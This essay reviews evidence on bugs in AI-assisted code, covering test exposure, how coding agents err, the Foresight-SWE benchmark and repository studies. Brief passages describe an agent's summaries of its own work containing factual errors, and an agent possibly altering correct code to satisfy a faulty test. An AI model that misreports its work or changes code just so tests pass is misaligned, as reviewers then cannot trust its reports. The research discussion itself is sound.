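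Instead of drawing random tests from the operational profile, programmers more often use *coverage testing*, in which they try to run every path through the code at least once. Cobb and Mills, who were promoting a development method based on random usage tests, calculated from Adams's data that usage testing is about 20 times as effective as coverage testing at raising the mean time to failure. Usage tests find the defects that cause frequent failures first, whereas coverage tests are as likely to find a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years as one that causes a failure every year.

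That is a good argument if all failures do similar damage. If the rare ones are much worse, the argument favors coverage tests instead, because usage tests will almost never reach those failures. But usage tests, unlike coverage tests, give an estimate of the failure rate. A careful team therefore needs both, and should apply the rule of three only to the usage tests.

### Why young code looks cleaner than it is

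The same arithmetic applies to bug counts, with months of use replacing the number of tests. If a defect causes failures at an average rate λ and researchers follow the code for a time T, the chance that it causes at least one failure is 1 − e^(−λT).

Two hypothetical programs have the same 100 defects and are used equally heavily. Twenty of the defects cause a failure once a month on average, thirty once a year, and fifty once in 25 years. Users report each defect the first time it causes a failure. One program came out three months ago and the other three years ago.

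| How often each defect causes a failure | Defects present | Found after 3 months | Found after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 20 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Once a year | 30 | 6.6 | 28.5 |
| Once in 25 years | 50 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 26.1 | 54.2 |

Anyone who counted the reported bugs would conclude that the newer program was twice as good. If it had twice as many defects of every kind, the counts would be 52 and 54, and the two programs would look about equal.

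The comparison can also be biased against new code. Suppose engineers repair each defect as soon as users report it, and a study compares how often the two programs fail now. Each program fails about 15 times in its first month, but after three years of repairs, the older one fails about once every four months. The new code therefore looks much worse, even though both programs started with the same quality. The direction of the bias depends on whether a study counts all the bugs found so far or only current failures.

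This matters for research on AI tools because most AI-assisted code is young. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), for example, compares bug-fixing activity in software projects before and after they adopted AI, over periods of unequal length.

Following both sets of code for the same number of months only roughly equalizes their exposure, because two features released on the same day may differ a thousandfold in use. Lyu describes how researchers in the 1970s made better predictions when they measured the time a processor spent running the program instead of calendar time.

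Following AI-written and human-written code for the same length of time also leaves most rare defects in both uncounted. In the example, three months of observation found 95% of the monthly defects and 1% of those in the rarest class. A short study therefore mostly measures frequent defects. If an AI tool introduced fewer frequent defects than people do but more rare ones, such a study would show an improvement, and it might take years for anyone to discover the increase in rare defects. Early bugs may also differ from later ones in kind as well as frequency. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large IBM operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its faults changed over that time.

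### Whether more code means less exposure

AI tools might also keep bugs hidden for longer. The blogger fffej compares latent bugs to insurance claims that are "incurred but not reported", such as a car crash at Christmas that the driver reports in January. Insurers estimate these claims from past experience, and software teams similarly learn how long their releases usually take to become stable. But fffej expects AI to increase the amount of code much more than its use. Each piece of code will then get less use, its bugs will take longer to surface, and a team that relies on its old experience will declare the code stable too soon.

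If the same amount of use is spread evenly over ten times as much code, a defect that used to cause a failure once a year will cause one every ten years on average. The chance of finding it within a year falls from 63% to less than 10%.

The best evidence on whether code is growing faster than use comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases rose by only 30%, so each release now contains about twice as many commits. Lines of code changed rose about seventeenfold,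 but this overstates the growth of programs because it includes rewritten lines and because agents tend to write verbose code.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the extra software. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled over a similar period. Google's app store grew less, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, barely grew. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of these platforms. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

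fffej's premise therefore holds for new apps. There are more of them, but their total early use is about the same, so the average new app gets less. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because people have limited attention for new ones. They had barely a year of data on apps from the period of coding agents, so use may still catch up.

The premise is much less certain for the software that most people depend on. The study did not cover companies' internal and business software, and much AI-assisted code goes into products that already have many users. Customers of a large online shop will use a changed payment page millions of times on its first day, however much other code the company wrote that week. People have never used all parts of a program equally, so the exposure argument is strongest for extra options, settings and small tools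 that exist because AI made them easy to write.

When an AI tool rewrites a function that has run for ten years, it replaces code that has lost most of its frequent bugs. The new code has not yet been exposed to any use, even if the program is no longer than before. But frequent rewriting also deletes some rare bugs before anyone triggers them.

Companies could make up part of the missing exposure by having AI agents act as users. This would help most with crashes, which a machine can recognise easily. It would help less with wrong results, because of the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing what the correct result should be. Simulated users will also miss bugs that appear only when real users do something nobody expected.

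### When rarely used code still does serious harm

A natural reply to fffej is that code with few users can harm only a few people. If use falls to a tenth, so does the number of failures per month. If engineers repair a defect after its first failure, it causes only one failure, whether that comes in the first week or the tenth year. Lower use then delays the harm without increasing it, although the repair may be harder after ten years. This reply seems right for an app with nine ratings, and probably for most of the apps that Demirer and colleagues counted.

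Waiting for users to find bugs is reasonable only if each failure does limited damage, so it makes no sense for code that rarely runs because it is for emergencies. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system acts only when something else has already gone wrong, and a company may restore its whole database from a backup once in a decade. Such code gets almost no exposure in normal operation, and its first failure may come during a real emergency. Engineers have to create artificial emergencies often to find the bugs before then.

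Shared components are another exception. Suppose a thousand companies use the same small library in a program that each runs 1,000 times a day, and the library has a defect that shows once in a million runs. Each company sees it about once in 2.7 years and may dismiss it as chance. Together they see it about once a day. If the trigger reaches all of them at once, as a date or a change in a common data format can, they all fail on the same day. Separately written programs can also fail in similar ways if the same AI tools wrote them. In the experiment with coding agents, 14 of the 59 programs gave exactly 421 wrong outputs on the same million inputs. When The Shape of Code ran two of the 14 on other inputs, the counts differed slightly, so the mistakes in those two were probably similar but not identical.

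The reply fails against attackers, who choose their own inputs, as they could with Heartbleed. An option that no customer has ever switched on can give an attacker as good a way in as a popular one, provided the attacker can reach it from outside. The trigger rate in normal use and the number of users are therefore poor guides to the danger of such defects.

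## What kinds of errors AI coding tools make

A coding agent usually tests its code and fixes the errors it finds before anyone else sees the work. Critics fear that reviewers will also miss the errors that remain. Whether the critics are right depends on the kind of errors that remain rather than the number.

### How a coding agent makes a change

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model's commands. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add free delivery for orders over $50 to an online shop. The model might first issue a command to search for every file that mentions delivery. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model issues its next command. In this way the agent reads the files that look relevant, edits some of them, writes a few tests and runs them. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises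 the code and tries again. Once the tests pass, it summarizes its work and often opens a pull request. In experiments on tasks from real projects, Patel and colleagues allowed most models 250 steps.

This loop removes many mistakes that show up immediately, because code that doesn't start, or that crashes on an ordinary order, will fail almost any test. Other mistakes survive, often because the request left something out. Here, the developer didn't say whether the $50 counts before or after a discount. Someone who has worked at the shop for years would know, or know whom to ask, but an agent may pick the more likely reading and carry on.

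The agent also never reads most of a large program. It opens the files that its searches turn up, so an agent adding free delivery to a shop may miss the refund code, which assumes every customer paid for delivery. Customers who got free delivery and returned their order would then be refunded a charge they never paid. In a long task, an agent can also lose track of things it read or wrote earlier.

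The agent stops when the tests pass, but it wrote some of those tests itself, and the others predate the idea of free delivery.

### Tests that share the code's misunderstanding

A test can only check for what its author expected. If an agent takes "free delivery on orders over $50" to include an order of exactly $50, it may write code that gives free delivery at $50 and a test that expects this, and the test will pass. A reviewer who skims the results will see that the agent tested the borderline case and may be less likely to check it.

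Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 100 changes. Six are slips in carrying out a correct plan, and four are misreadings of the request. Its tests catch five of the slips and none of the misreadings. Fixing those five slips halves the number of errors but raises the share that are misreadings from 40% to 80%. If the agent writes more tests based on the same readings, it may catch the last slip, but it will still miss all four misreadings.

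People who test their own code have the same problem, which is one reason companies want someone else to review it. A second AI system can do some of this reviewing, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined this loop in a program written entirely by Claude. The program has 21,000 lines of Python and works out the format of messages that Apple's software uses. Claude also wrote a test suite of about the same size, and produced both over several weeks in response to 678 instructions from a human user. A project's saved history shows only finished changes, so Leith searched the session logs for tests that failed and then passed after Claude had edited something.

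The surviving logs covered 105 occasions when Claude wrote code. In 15 of these (14.3%), the tests exposed a real error, which Claude fixed before saving the change. Only four of the errors were in the program itself, while eight were in newly written tests. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the program correctly but had not updated the tests to match.

The large share of faulty tests matters because a failing test shows only that the test and the code disagree, and the agent must work out which is wrong. If it changes correct code to satisfy a faulty test, it adds a defect and the test passes. Leith doesn't report this happening, but his method could not have found cases where the test and the program were wrong in the same way, because no test would have failed. The 14.3% is therefore a minimum. There is no comparable figure for human programmers, because nobody routinely records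 the mistakes they fix before saving their work.

Some problems in Claude's program were found only later. Between 16 and 21 of the project's 210 saved changes, depending on which of two AI models classified them, were responses to such problems. In some cases a test had failed. In others, two ways of decoding the same input had given different answers, or an outside tool had rejected the program's output. An outside tool is an especially useful check because its definition of valid output doesn't come from the agent.

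### Whether agents foresee defects that nobody mentions

Patel and colleagues turned their 212 pairs of faulty and repairing pull requests into a benchmark called Foresight-SWE, published in November 2026. For each pair, they gave an agent the project as it stood before the faulty change and a description of what that change was meant to do. The description did not mention the defect. They then ran the tests for the original task, followed by hidden tests taken from the later repair.

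On average, the eleven models completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases, but both completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and avoided the defect | Share of completed tasks without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7% | 11.3% | 14% |
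| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 6.1% | 33% |
| Average of all eleven | 60.7% | 14.8% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest, mainly because it failed most of the original tasks. When it did complete one, it avoided the defect about as often as Opus 5, perhaps because it completed few of the hard ones. Across all the models, about three in four of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the hidden ones, so a team that relied on the original tests would have accepted them.

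One case that all eleven models failed involved a Python library that builds a class, a template for data, from a list of fields. Users can supply a function that adjusts the list. The library used to check the order of the fields before running the user's function, and the task was to make it run the function first. Many of these functions return a *generator*, which produces its values once and is then empty. After the change, the library read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. The fix was one line that stored the values before anything read them.

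Most of the other repairs were also small. Patel and colleagues had an AI model grade the repairs, and it estimated that 125 of the 212 would take under fifteen minutes. The agents completed the task and avoided the defect in 18.3% of cases when the repair was easy, but in only 2.1% when it was hard. They also did worse when the defect produced a wrong result without an error message (12.5%) than when it produced an error (18.5%).

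The agents could usually fix a defect once they knew about it. When Patel and colleagues described the defects to five of the models, they fixed 91.2% of them. The same five had scored 19.9% without being told. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the uninformed agents also had to complete the original task. These five did so in about 75% of cases, so they could not have scored higher than that even if they had avoided every defect. Most of the gap remains after allowing for this, and it comes from the agents failing to think of the problem.

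### Asking agents to look harder

Patel and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, an instruction to look for *edge cases*, which are unusual inputs or conditions that a description may not mention. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, and Claude Opus 5's from 24.5% to 32.5%, though the share of original tasks each completed fell by about two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's combined score fell from 17.0% to 13.7%, and the share of original tasks it completed fell from 60% to 45%.

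The researchers also had the agents review their finished changes, using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. This raised the combined score of all three models, to 35.8% for Opus 5, 24.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18.4% for Sonnet 5. But all three completed fewer of the original tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 84% to 70%. According to the paper's introduction, popular code-review skills, which are ready-made instructions for agents, did not help. The paper gives detailed results only for the built-in commands.

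Extra care can introduce new errors, as a case from aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, shows. The original developers fixed a bug that released connections too early, but their fix confused closing a connection with releasing it for reuse. Opus 5 at first made the same mistake. With the instruction about edge cases, it avoided that mistake but also cleaned up other parts of the code, and those changes made it fail the original task.

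Agents do poorly even when finding bugs is their only task. Patel and colleagues cite two other benchmarks in which agents had to find and fix bugs in a project without any bug report. The best success rate was 20.0% on one and 9.5% on the other.

### Why the scores are not a comparison with people

Foresight-SWE cannot show that agents have less foresight than people. Patel and colleagues chose only cases in which human developers had missed the defect, so the original human change always fails the hidden tests and the human score is zero. This doesn't mean that Opus 5 is better than the developers, because the hidden tests check for one known human mistake in each case. An agent might avoid that mistake and make another that the developers had avoided.

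In a fair comparison, people and agents would do the same randomly chosen tasks, and researchers would check both sets of results for every kind of defect.

Some of the agents' misses may also be copies of human mistakes, because the 35 projects are popular and public, and the models may have seen the original faulty changes during training. A model that remembered the later repair would instead have an advantage, but Patel and colleagues point out that even the best score was low. They think a model that had memorised the faulty change would show an even larger problem with foresight, because it would be reintroducing a known defect.

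The benchmark has some smaller weaknesses. For most cases, the researchers used an automatic method that traces a repaired line back to the change that last touched it, which sometimes identifies the wrong change. They filtered the results with AI models, and a colleague who checked a sample agreed with about 91% of the pairings of repair and change. The scoring also doesn't penalise checks for impossible situations, so an agent that filled its code with them could score well.

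### The mistakes that developers report

Foresight-SWE tests for one kind of error, the overlooked case. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range, drawn from three sources: 230 saved changes on GitHub from 2022 to 2025 in which developers said they were fixing an AI tool's mistake, 453 exchanges in published ChatGPT conversations that contained a coding mistake, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. It lists 87 types of problem. About 39% of the problems recorded were wrong behaviour, and a quarter were errors that stop a program from building or running. Most of the rest concerned code that was messy, slow or badly documented.

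Many of the mistakes happened because the tool lacked information. GitHub Copilot, for instance, updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL. The script also contained a *checksum*, a long number used to confirm that a download is intact. Copilot could not work out the new checksum from the code, so it made one up. With the wrong checksum, the script would have rejected the correct file after downloading it.

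Other mistakes happened when the tools lost track of earlier work. At one developer's request, ChatGPT wrote a function that filled in default values. When the developer then asked for the program to handle more kinds of data, ChatGPT wrote a new version without the function. In another conversation, ChatGPT wrote tests based on guesses about code it had written a few messages earlier. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said AI tools had left out features they had asked for.

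Tufano and colleagues could identify the cause of 186 problems. The developer's request caused 70 of them. In 43 of those 70, the request left out a requirement, which was the most common single cause they reported. The model lost track of a long conversation in 28 cases and invented a function that didn't exist in 27.

Some types of error turned up mainly in conversations, before the developer had saved the code. Others turned up mainly in saved code.

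| Type of error | In conversations | In saved code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall method | 54 | 7 |
| Function that does not exist | 47 | 15 |
| Missing edge case | 25 | 13 |
| Wrong condition, such as "at least" for "more than" | 4 | 11 |
| Too little error handling | 1 | 12 |

Developers seem to notice a wrong method or a missing function almost immediately. A wrong condition or missing error handling often causes no trouble until an unusual input arrives, by which time the code is part of the project. This evidence only loosely supports the argument that rarely triggered defects get furthest through development, because the conversations and the saved changes come from different projects and tools. The researchers also picked conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised, which favours errors that the developer saw at once.

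The list also contains only errors that somebody noticed and blamed on AI, so it can't show how common each type is or whether people make the same mistakes as often.

### How the defects differ from those in human code

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared AI-written code with code written by people. They took 787,562 functions, or short units of code, from public projects in Python, Java and C. Three AI models per language wrote their own version of each function from its description. The researchers then ran static analysis on all the versions and sorted the warnings by type.

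The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the missing lines are mostly error handling, input checks and code for unusual situations. That would explain overlooked edge cases, but they did not test whether any of the functions worked. The human functions may also have been longer because their projects had spent years adding checks after users ran into problems.

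The human code had warnings typical of large, old programs, such as warnings about functions with too many branches or code that uses parts of another component marked as private. In the AI code, a frequent problem was functions that accept an input and never use it. The three models' Python code had between 33,000 and 213,000 of these, compared with 27,000 in the human code. Most are probably harmless, but a payment function that ignored the currency it was given would run without an error and charge some customers the wrong amount.

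Security warnings varied by language. In C, the AI models produced fewer of the classic errors in which a program writes past the end of its memory, but more *race conditions*. In a race condition, a program checks something, such as who owns a file, and another process changes it before the program acts. These errors depend on timing, so ordinary tests often miss them.

These results describe old models, including GPT-3.5 for some of the Python and Java code. All the models wrote single functions without seeing the rest of the program or running any tests. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. Its functions were 79% to 99% as long as the human ones, depending on the language. They had 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the mix of types was similar. Opus 4.8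 still did worse on security, with security warnings on 30% of the tasks, compared with 23% for people. In C, its code had 18 warnings for race conditions and the human code had 9, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

The earlier differences in length and defect type therefore seem largely limited to older models. However, static analysis would miss errors such as code that mistakenly gives a shop's customers free delivery on orders of exactly $50.

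### Whether AI errors are harder to see

Nineteen of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed said AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code. Eight said many AI errors resemble human ones, and almost all said some bugs are specific to AI. These are the impressions of a small group the researchers recruited through personal contacts. People also remember bugs that took days to find more readily than bugs they fixed quickly.

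Many errors peculiar to AI are easy to see. A program that calls a nonexistent function fails when it reaches the call, and a made-up checksum stops the download. An agent that runs its own code will catch most of these errors before a reviewer sees them. Human errors can also be very hard to see. All the defects in Foresight-SWE got into projects under human review, and most of them gave no error message.

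Reviewers may still find AI code harder to judge, because they lose some of the usual signs of trouble. Clumsy or inconsistent code often shows where a human author was struggling, but AI code can be tidy and still wrong. A reviewer can also ask a colleague which parts they were unsure about, but an agent's answers to such questions are not always right. Leith checked thousands of Claude's statements about the program it was writing and found at least one factual error in roughly every fourth or fifth reply. About 94% of its simple statements of fact and 89% of its diagnoses of a problem's cause were correct. At one point, Claude wrote that raising a certain limit would restore some missing values. When the user had it test this, none came back, because the bug was somewhere else. A reviewer who has no time to read the code and relies on the agent's summary would accept mistakes like this.

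None of these studies shows that a mistake by an AI tool is harder to spot than the same mistake by a person. On present evidence, most AI errors that survive testing are familiar ones, such as a case nobody considered or a requirement nobody wrote down. They seem hard to spot mainly because the agent has already fixed the errors that were easy to find. Careful programmers do this too, so the difference between AI and human code may be small. To measure it, researchers could give reviewers a mix of human and AI changes with similar defects, without revealing who wrote which, and count the defects they find in each group.

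## Whether AI-assisted code has more bugs: studies and outages

If most errors in AI-assisted code are of familiar kinds, it matters how often they occur. Researchers have compared AI and human changes in thousands of real projects, and their results seem to conflict. An AI reviewer found about two thirds more problems in AI-assisted changes than in human ones. A static-analysis tool gave fewer warnings per line for AI code. Studies that traced bugs to their origin found that AI changes were the source less often than human ones.

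### Problems that a reviewer flags

CodeRabbit sells an AI system that reads pull requests and comments on problems. In December 2025 the company published a comparison of 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 apparently written by people alone. Its system flagged an average of 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human one. Logic and correctness errors were about 75% more common in the AI-assisted group, and readability problems were about three times as common.

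CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this result, because companies that worry about AI code are its likely customers. It counted anything its own system flagged as an "issue", which could be a real bug, a matter of taste or a false alarm. The count is per pull request, so longer ones will tend to have more issues. CodeRabbit sorted the pull requests by visible signs of AI use, so some of the "human" ones may have had help from AI.

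Even if the figures are right, they describe code before anyone has corrected it. Programmers can fix what a reviewer flags, so the comparison measures how many problems reach review and is weak evidence of how many get past it.

### Warnings from static analysis

Static analysis can check far more code, because a program applies the same rules to every change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used it on 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects. Each commit explicitly showed that one of five AI assistants had worked on it, for example by listing the assistant as an author. The researchers analysed the affected files just before and just after each commit, and counted a warning as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed.

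The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were *code smells*, which make code harder to read or maintain but don't necessarily make it behave wrongly. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Correctness issues appeared in only 1,650 commits, or about one in 183.

In about four fifths of the correctness issues, the code used a name without defining it. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin wrote a function that passed on a value called "cache", which did not exist. The function would fail whenever anyone called it, yet the maintainers took 42 days to fix it. Even a bug that appears every time can therefore last for weeks if few people use that part of the program.

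Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the project, and 22.7% of those they could track were. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, which suggests that developers remove most of these issues early or not at all. Some removals were accidental, because an issue also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the file. When the researchers checked a sample of the issues reported by the tools by hand, about 14% were false alarms.

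Liu and colleagues explain that they could not assemble a reliable set of purely human commits to compare with the AI commits, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Their figures therefore can't show whether AI assistants introduce more issues than people do. The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

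*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a comparison group to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same months in similar projects that didn't. If warnings rise in both groups, researchers attribute only the extra rise among adopters to the tool. This is valid if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, which researchers can show is plausible but can't prove.

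The study compared 807 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects. Adopters added nearly four times as many lines as expected in the first month and about one and a half times as many in the second, but the gain then faded. Static-analysis warnings rose by 29.7% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 40.7%, and both increases lasted.

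Most of the extra warnings came from the extra code. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, although it still made the code somewhat more complex. The comparison projects had probably also used AI, especially older tools such as Copilot, so the study measures the effect of adding an agent to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025.

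In March 2026, Mao, Zhao and colleagues published a line-for-line comparison of AI-generated and human code, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched public code for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. They matched each piece with up to two pieces of human code of similar length from the same project, in the same language and preferably the same folder. To be fairly sure that people had written the matches, they took them from before the project's first known use of AI.

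CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines for the AI code and 13.56 for the human code. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost the same, at 0.514 and 0.520. Much of the overall gap came from warnings about harmless code, namely values that the program never uses and code that it never runs. These warnings made up 44.6% of the AI total and 51.0% of the human total. Without them, the rates are about 5.6 for the AI code and 6.6 for the human code, so the AI code has 16% fewer warnings instead of 26% fewer. AI code had more high-risk warnings than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

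Mao and colleagues also tracked later changes to the code. AI-assisted and human code differed little in the first week. Over 30 and 90 days, developers edited the AI-assisted code more and were slightly more likely to make a change described as a fix. This is some evidence of problems that surface late, but the matching may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers chose human code from periods when a project's size was stable, and such code is likely to need less reworking than code written while a project is growing.

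Both groups in this comparison are also unusual. Most of the AI code came from general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, rather than coding agents. A developer who labels a function as AI-generated may also check it more carefully than one who pastes it in without labeling it.

### Tracing bugs back to the change that caused them

Warnings are only a rough guide to bugs. A more direct method starts from a repair and looks for the earlier change that made it necessary. The standard version is called SZZ, after its inventors' initials. A program searches a project's history for changes whose descriptions contain words such as "fix" or "crash". It then finds the most recent earlier edit to each line that the repair altered or deleted, and labels that edit a *bug-inducing change*. If a developer corrects "at least $50" to "more than $50" in a shop's code for free delivery, SZZ labels the previous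 change to that line as bug-inducing.

SZZ makes many mistakes. A change described as "fix typo" may not repair a bug, and the last person to edit a line may only have changed its spacing. SZZ also can't trace a repair that only adds lines, because there is no old line to look up. This matters particularly for AI code, because agents often overlook unusual cases, and the repair may be a new check that replaces nothing.

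Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied SZZ to 2,275 merged pull requests by coding agents and the same number by people. The two groups came from the same Python projects and the same periods, but the researchers did not match them by task. They divided each project's time with agents into four equal parts. In all four, the agents' pull requests contained a bug-inducing change less often than the human ones did. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was negligible in size.

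In an earlier test on known cases, the tracing software found 67% of the real bug-inducing changes, and only 39% of the changes it flagged had really caused a bug. Errors on this scale can hide a large difference between AI and human code. Suppose that in two equal groups, 120 AI changes and 80 human changes really cause bugs. The software would find about 80 of the AI changes and 54 of the human ones, but it would also flag about 210 changes that caused no bugs. If these divide evenly between the groups, the totals become 185 and 159, so the AI group appears to have 16% more bug-inducing changes when it really has 50% more.

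The study also left little time to find bugs, since it ended on 20 November 2025. OpenAI's Codex, which wrote almost two thirds of the agent pull requests in the study, came out in May of that year, so its changes were at most about six months old. The agents' rate of bug-inducing changes fell in the second half of each project's period. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to use the agents better or that the agents had improved. A simpler explanation is that people had had less time to find bugs in the newer changes.

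Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, reported a much larger difference in AI's favour. Their paper is mainly a census of AI use across more than 180 million code repositories, and this result appears in the body of its first version, from June 2026, but not in the abstract. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether the previous change to the same file had come from an AI agent. They divided the share of fixes that followed an AI change by AI's share of all changes in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that fixes follow AI changes as often as expected by chance. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

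These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. The shortcut attributes a bug to the previous change to the file, which may have nothing to do with it. Khosravani and Mockus compared the shortcut with line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and in 99% of them the two methods agreed on whether AI or a person made the earlier change. But line-by-line SZZ attributed only 1.1% of these cases to AI, so a method that always picked a person would have agreed almost as often. They also counted only fixes made by people, which leaves out any AI bugs that developers had an agent fix.

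The ratio can fall below 1 even when AI and human changes are equal in quality, if the count includes fixes from before a project adopted the agent. For example, a project might have 900 human changes before adoption, followed by 100 human and 100 AI changes. AI made 9% of all changes. If one human change in ten is a bug fix, only a tenth of the fixes come after adoption, and about half of those will follow an AI change. That is 5% of all fixes, which gives a ratio of 0.55.

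Khosravani and Mockus call the tracing result the weakest of their quality measures. Their data was missing between 15% and 46% of the later changes, so the previous change they could see was often not the actual previous change.

This problem affects their figures on reverts less. Developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's changes, compared with 1.6% of human changes in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% against 0.90% for humans. OpenHands had a higher rate than humans, at 1.38% against 1.03%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed 802 developers at one company, also found no rise in reverts as AI use grew. People mostly revert a change because it causes obvious trouble soon after release, so these figures reflect frequent bugs.

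### How the results fit together

The studies count different things, and they divide by different things.

| Study | What it counts | Result for AI-assisted code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Problems flagged per pull request | 68% more than in human code |
| Liu and colleagues | Commits that add a warning | About 9%, with no human comparison |
| He and colleagues | Warnings in the whole project | 30% more, mostly because projects grew |
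| Mao and colleagues | Warnings per thousand lines | 26% fewer, but equally many high-risk ones |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Pull requests later blamed for a bug | Slightly fewer |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Human bug fixes that follow an AI change | 44% to 67% fewer than chance predicts |

Several of these can be true at once. If a project grows from 10,000 lines to 14,000 while its warnings fall from 13 to 12 per thousand lines, its total number of warnings rises 29%, from 130 to 168. Similarly, an agent may submit more flawed code than a person does, but the merged code can be just as good if reviewers correct or reject the worst of it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests, which made up about 77% of the agents' pull requests and roughly 85% of the human ones.

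The kind of work matters at least as much. In the same study, agents worked most often on documentation, tests and updates to other people's components, and a correction to documentation is very unlikely to crash a program. An agent that gets easier work can have a lower overall bug rate than people even if it is more likely to cause bugs in both easy and hard changes. Suppose people cause bugs in 1% of easy changes and 10% of hard ones, and 70% of their changes are hard. They then cause bugs in 7.3% of their changes overall. An agent that is 1.5 times as likely to cause a bug in either kind of change, but gets hard work only 30% of the time, causes bugs in 5.6% of its changes.

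Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that agents always do the same sort of work. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of the Devin pull requests whose type they could identify, but only 21% of the changes Devin saved directly to projects. For bug fixes, the shares were 27% and 46%. Studies of pull requests also mostly capture Codex, which was almost absent from the census of direct changes, where Claude Code was prominent. The two tracing studies therefore examined largely different tools doing different kinds of work.

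Another difficulty is that nobody knows which code humans wrote. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for explicit signs of AI in almost 590,000 changes to widely used open-source packages, and found them in 2.93% of the changes made in the year to July 2026. The monthly share rose from 0.48% to 5.32% over that year. Real use was almost certainly much higher. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers said they used AI tools or planned to. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 changes made with Claude Code when they searched only for the tool's account, and 850,157 when they also searched the descriptions of changes. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* (2026) warns that the traces agents leave are partial, differ between agents and change quickly.

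Unmarked AI-assisted code gets counted as human, which makes the two groups look more alike. If AI-assisted changes cause 30 bugs per thousand and human changes cause 20, but 40% of the changes labeled human are really AI-assisted, the group labeled human will show 24 bugs per thousand, and the measured difference will shrink from 50% to 25%. Mislabeling alone can't make the worse group look better than the other. But people who disclose their use of AI may be more careful than people who don't, and that could reverse the result.

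The studies also describe tools that developers have since replaced. The projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor before April 2025, the pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced predate late November 2025, and even the census stops in April 2026. Newer models may well do better, and people may trust them with harder work. Foresight-SWE tests more recent models, but it has no fair human comparison.

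On this evidence, merged AI-assisted code in public projects probably doesn't have several times as many ordinary bugs as human code, at least for the tasks people have given AI. All of these studies could easily have missed a difference of 20% or 30% in either direction.

### What the studies can say about rare bugs

Very little of this evidence applies to bugs that appear once in a million uses. The tracing studies, the revert counts and the extra fixes that Mao and colleagues found all depend on people noticing a problem fairly soon, so they mostly reflect frequent bugs.

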